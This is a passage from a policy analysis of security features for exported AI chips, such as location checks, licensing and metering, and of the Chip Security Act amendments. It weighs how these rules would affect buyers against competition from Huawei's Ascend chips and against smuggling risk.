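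Chinese customers probably take most of that output. Huawei's Eric Xu has said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which relays The Register. His claim is weak evidence that Chinese buyers prefer Huawei, because the American and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales there. But if his claim is true, there may be few Ascends left for a neocloud in Malaysia or Norway. Buyers who abandoned American chips would also bid up the price of the remaining Ascends, making it more attractive to stay with American chips.

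The gap may be much smaller for some kinds of work. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, that its new model produces 1,589 tokens (pieces of words) a second on each Ascend chip, about the same as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300. This compares different models as well as different chips. M4 also keeps some of its working data on solid-state drives to get around the limits of the chip's fast memory, and a buyer running another model might not get the same speed. Still, Nvidia's hardware may have little or no advantage for a company that only wants to serve M4, depending on prices.

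Switching also means changing software, because developers have spent years writing AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A company that serves one popular model might have to adapt very little code, while a laboratory that writes new training code every week would have to keep adapting it. Somala and Bye list better software as one of Huawei's aims, alongside faster chips and larger groups of connected chips.

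The lead could shrink, though Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 and will still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The same article says Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Nvidia's new location requirement and Washington's new export licenses both apply in Malaysia, so Huawei may find some of the buyers most frustrated by these rules there.

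Downing also names Google, AMD, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI as Nvidia's rivals in running models. All four are American, so a law covering all exports of advanced chips would apply to them too.

Older chips are an awkward alternative for buyers who don't already own them. Owners can keep running them, though they do less work than newer chips for the same floor space and electricity. But a law may also cover second-hand sales. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered in June for the House defense bill, would apply to transfers within a foreign country as well as to exports. A Malaysian company that sold its old Nvidia chips to another Malaysian company would therefore probably have to make sure they had a security mechanism.

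Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so a foreign company could avoid the location check by renting computing from an American data center. Renting would suit a company that only objects to having its own site located, but it would do little for one that fears losing access, since the data center's operator can cut off a customer without any license system. Renting would not help most neoclouds, because their business is owning the chips.

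American chips therefore probably have a large advantage for a developer training big models, but may have almost none for a company that only serves a Chinese model. The example with 100 buyers gives everyone the same 10%, but in practice the first low-risk buyers to leave could be those who barely mind a location check and have an equally good alternative.

### Location checks now, other features later

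Congress is likely to decide soon, because Senator Tim Scott's approval was the last its leaders needed to add the chip bills to the defense bill, according to Faisal.

The original Chip Security Act would have required location checks first and a study of other features afterwards. Huizenga's June text keeps the two stages but makes the first one slower and less demanding. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism, which could still be an audit, a written attestation or a ping. The text would bar location checks that require physical changes to a chip.

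This first stage is probably near the light end of the range for a location check in the example. It would be lightest for American companies. Firms with headquarters in the United States, their subsidiaries, and others that the Commerce Department judged reliable could file an attestation, a statement confirming that they can account for all of their chips. An American cloud company with a data center in Johor might only have to file this statement, while a nearby Malaysian competitor had to answer pings. The Malaysian company might resent the unequal treatment more than the pings themselves.

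The later stage is more open-ended. Commerce would have to assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment, then annually for three more years. It could examine ways to prevent tampering and any other method of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which could include a workload meter. Offline licensing seems less likely, because the clause about kill switches remains in the text.

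Commerce would have two years after each assessment to impose the new requirements, so it could impose the last of them about seven years after enactment, when a chip bought next year might be obsolete.

Under Huizenga's text, the enhanced features would apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. On a plain reading, a company that installed its chips before the new rule and kept them would not have to add anything, though the chips would lose some resale value if the next owner had to add the features. Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, so owners might have to disclose more even if their chips never changed.

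The example shows why this limit matters. Suppose low-risk buyers saw a 50% chance that a location check would turn into all three features on chips they had already bought. Their aversion would then range up to 12%, halfway between 4% and 20%. With a 10% advantage, 15 of the 90 would leave, as many as would leave over licensing itself.

Huizenga also included a safeguard in case the advantage disappears. Commerce would assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips had become. It could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the foreign chips. The yearly assessment is sensible because a location check that is harmless today could drive many buyers away once Huawei's chips improve. But Commerce could grant the waiver only once foreign chips were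 present in "sufficient volume". By then, the buyers most willing to leave may have switched, rewritten their software and lost their reason to come back.

### Export access as a reward

Another approach is to give buyers something in return. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, the bill's text suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" for international partners.

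Earlier approval could be worth far more to a neocloud than a location check costs. In the earlier example, getting chips approved a month sooner brought in up to $2,160 of extra rent per chip, while the check cost $33 a year, or $165 over five years. If the gain were the full $2,160, an 8% chance of earlier approval would cover the five-year cost.

However, the June text doesn't guarantee any buyer earlier approval. It directs Commerce to send Congress a report within 210 days recommending changes to export controls. The previous year's draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), declared it the sense of Congress that the United States could foster goodwill by supplying allies with advanced computing, but such declarations aren't binding. A buyer who has been waiting months for a license might reasonably want to see the faster procedure before counting on it.

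In January 2024, CNAS proposed firmer promises, which it called "advance export market commitments". It borrowed the idea from vaccines, where governments have guaranteed a market for a product before anyone has developed it. Commerce would publish a list of security features and commit to better export access for chips that had them. It might promise to consider lower-risk Chinese customers more favorably, to replace blanket rules with narrower ones, or not to extend controls to new countries.

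The promise would go to the chip makers because they would have to pay for the research. Buyers would benefit only if the makers' better access also made deliveries easier or larger. Buyers would also have to believe that a later administration would keep the promise, and Washington's sudden policy changes on the H20 and H200 give them some reason to doubt it.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, designed a version in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* in which the government tightens limits on ungoverned chips and leaves them unchanged for governed ones. He started from an exemption that let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 chips of the H100's power each year without a license. He valued 1,700 such chips at $42.5 million. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, he would cut the limit to 200 for ordinary chips and keep it at 1,700 for chips with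 a "High Security" certificate. A working, tamper-resistant location check could be enough to earn the certificate.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule behind this exemption in May 2025, so Burga's limits would need a new legal basis. They still show which buyers would respond to such an offer. A hospital that wanted 50 chips would have no reason to care about the certificate. A neocloud that wanted 1,000 would have a strong one, because without certified chips it would have to apply for a license to import 800 of them. A smuggler who wanted 1,700 uncertified chips could cheaply set up nine shell companies instead of one, although each additional company would increase the risk of getting caught.

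CNAS was willing to consider easier sales to some customers in China. Burga, who also worked on CNAS's December 2024 paper, would offer this reward only to allies and neutral countries, because a determined government might defeat any of these mechanisms. China's government has treated tracking as a reason to avoid American chips, so there may also be fewer Chinese buyers to win over than CNAS hoped in 2024.

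### Is a location check too little?

Location checks don't stop remote use or forbidden workloads, as CSIS points out, which undermines the example's assumption that all 10 high-risk buyers leave. If 6 of them want to ship chips to China and the other 4 want to rent their chips to forbidden customers, a location check alone would drive out only the 6. Requiring all three features might drive out the other 4, but at a 10% advantage it would also drive out 45 low-risk buyers, or about 11 for each of those 4.

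Checking the tenants directly would probably be cheaper. CSIS wants cloud companies to verify their customers, as banks must, and to monitor high-risk workloads. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access already covers some large overseas data centers. Such checks also intrude on privacy, and a determined customer can lie. But they mostly burden companies that rent out chips, whereas a meter in every chip would also burden buyers that use their own, such as hospitals.

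CNAS describes a feature called bandwidth bottlenecking, which would prevent forbidden training by limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Developers of the largest models need thousands of chips to work together, so a tight limit would stop them but hardly affect smaller users, such as a bank with 16 chips. Because the chips would be useless to frontier developers, trusted developers would need an exemption or different chips. The smallest sufficient set of features therefore depends on what the government is trying to prevent.

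Some buyers also worry that a small set of features will grow, and CNAS gave them a reason to. It argued that once the most powerful chips contained the relevant security features, the government wouldn't have to use them immediately and could respond quickly to new threats. The flexibility that attracts regulators is what alarms buyers. Assurances such as independent audits and control over updates would help, but the most reliable way to prevent the use of an off switch is to sell chips without the hardware for one. A government that later changed its mind would then have to wait for a new generation of chips.

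The hardest objection to answer is that a set of features acceptable to every buyer may not constrain any of them. If all 100 buyers accept a requirement, the smugglers among them may have accepted it because they know it doesn't work. Rehman, for example, criticizes the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random. A smuggler who knows the inspection date can borrow servers to show the inspectors.

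But high-risk buyers might also stay because the feature works. Someone who had planned to resell chips in China might decide the risk was too great and rent them out legally in Malaysia instead. He would count as a buyer who stayed, even though the location check had prevented a crime. Counting departures can't distinguish him from a smuggler with borrowed servers.

Attacking the feature would be a better test. CNAS recommends that the government hire people to try to break these mechanisms and offer a public prize for finding flaws in existing chips. Critics cited by CSIS say that smugglers could fool location checks with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. None of these makes a reply arrive sooner, so they shouldn't work if the chip's key is safe and the verifier ignores the chip's network address. A prize would give critics a reason to show that they do work. If skilled attackers failed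 for a year and low-risk buyers stayed on governed chips, the feature would probably be tolerable and useful.

### Matching features to buyers' risk

A government can treat buyers differently. CNAS suggested requiring early operating licenses only for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, and IAPS suggested that chip companies start location checks with the chips most likely to go missing. Huizenga's June text would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. Nvidia already requires its location tool only for neoclouds outside the United States.

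Suppose officials pick out the 20 riskiest-looking buyers in the example, and 8 of them are high-risk. These 20 must accept both licensing and a location check, while the other 80 need only the location check. With a 10% advantage, all 78 low-risk buyers among the 80 stay, as do 10 of the 12 among the 20. This keeps 88 low-risk buyers, compared with 75 if everyone needed a license. If the high-risk buyers all leave as before, they make up 10 of the 12 departures, or 83%, compared with 40% when everyone needs a license.

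It is hard to choose which 20 buyers should need licenses. If smugglers find out that Norwegian companies face lighter requirements, they can set up shell companies in Norway. If all 10 smugglers did this, the licenses would fall on 20 innocent buyers, about 3 of whom would leave, and the government would gain nothing. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide on its own. Its inspection record, its years in business and proof of real customers would be harder to fake, though relying on them would put honest new companies at a disadvantage.

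Being on the risky list may also increase a buyer's aversion. A Malaysian neocloud might mind a license more if its competitors in Europe didn't need one. Clear rules for getting off the list would help. For instance, a company that had answered its pings and passed surprise inspections for two years could automatically stop needing a license.

### Required for everyone, or optional?

If governance features are optional and bring no benefit, almost nobody will choose them. A company offered two Nvidia chips at the same price, identical except that one has a location check, would take the one without it unless the company had its own use for the check. The governed chip then has no advantage over the buyer's best alternative, which is the same chip without the check.

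An optional feature therefore needs an incentive to get buyers to accept it, just as a universal mandate relies on American chips' lead over Huawei's. If faster approval were worth 2% of the price, 45 of the 90 low-risk buyers would accept a location check. Officials could then concentrate their inspections on the remaining 55 buyers, who would include the 10 high-risk ones. If the inspections cost a low-risk buyer another 2% of the price, the other 45 low-risk buyers would accept the check too, and only the high-risk buyers would still refuse.

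Even this optimistic scenario would harm anyone who has an honest reason to refuse. A secretive but harmless company would face repeated inspections, which could reveal far more than the location check it had refused.

Under a universal mandate, buyers who refuse a feature turn to older or foreign chips, so American companies lose sales and Washington loses influence over those buyers. Under an optional scheme, they keep buying American chips without the feature, which weakens enforcement. A government worried mainly about Huawei should therefore find the optional scheme more attractive, while one worried mainly about smuggling should lean toward the mandate, at least while American chips are far ahead. CSIS prefers voluntary verification, with easier access for companies that cooperate and penalties for those that persistently break the rules.

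Some features could be required and others left optional. Burga thinks a universal requirement would be reasonable for ping-based location checks, because recent chips can already do them. He opposes requiring features that still need years of research, because chipmakers might have to install something slow, expensive or insecure. Washington could therefore require location checks on all exported chips and offer larger or faster shipments to buyers who also accepted licensing or metering. A neocloud could then refuse licensing and still buy American chips, though it would get fewer of them, or get them later, than a competitor that accepted.
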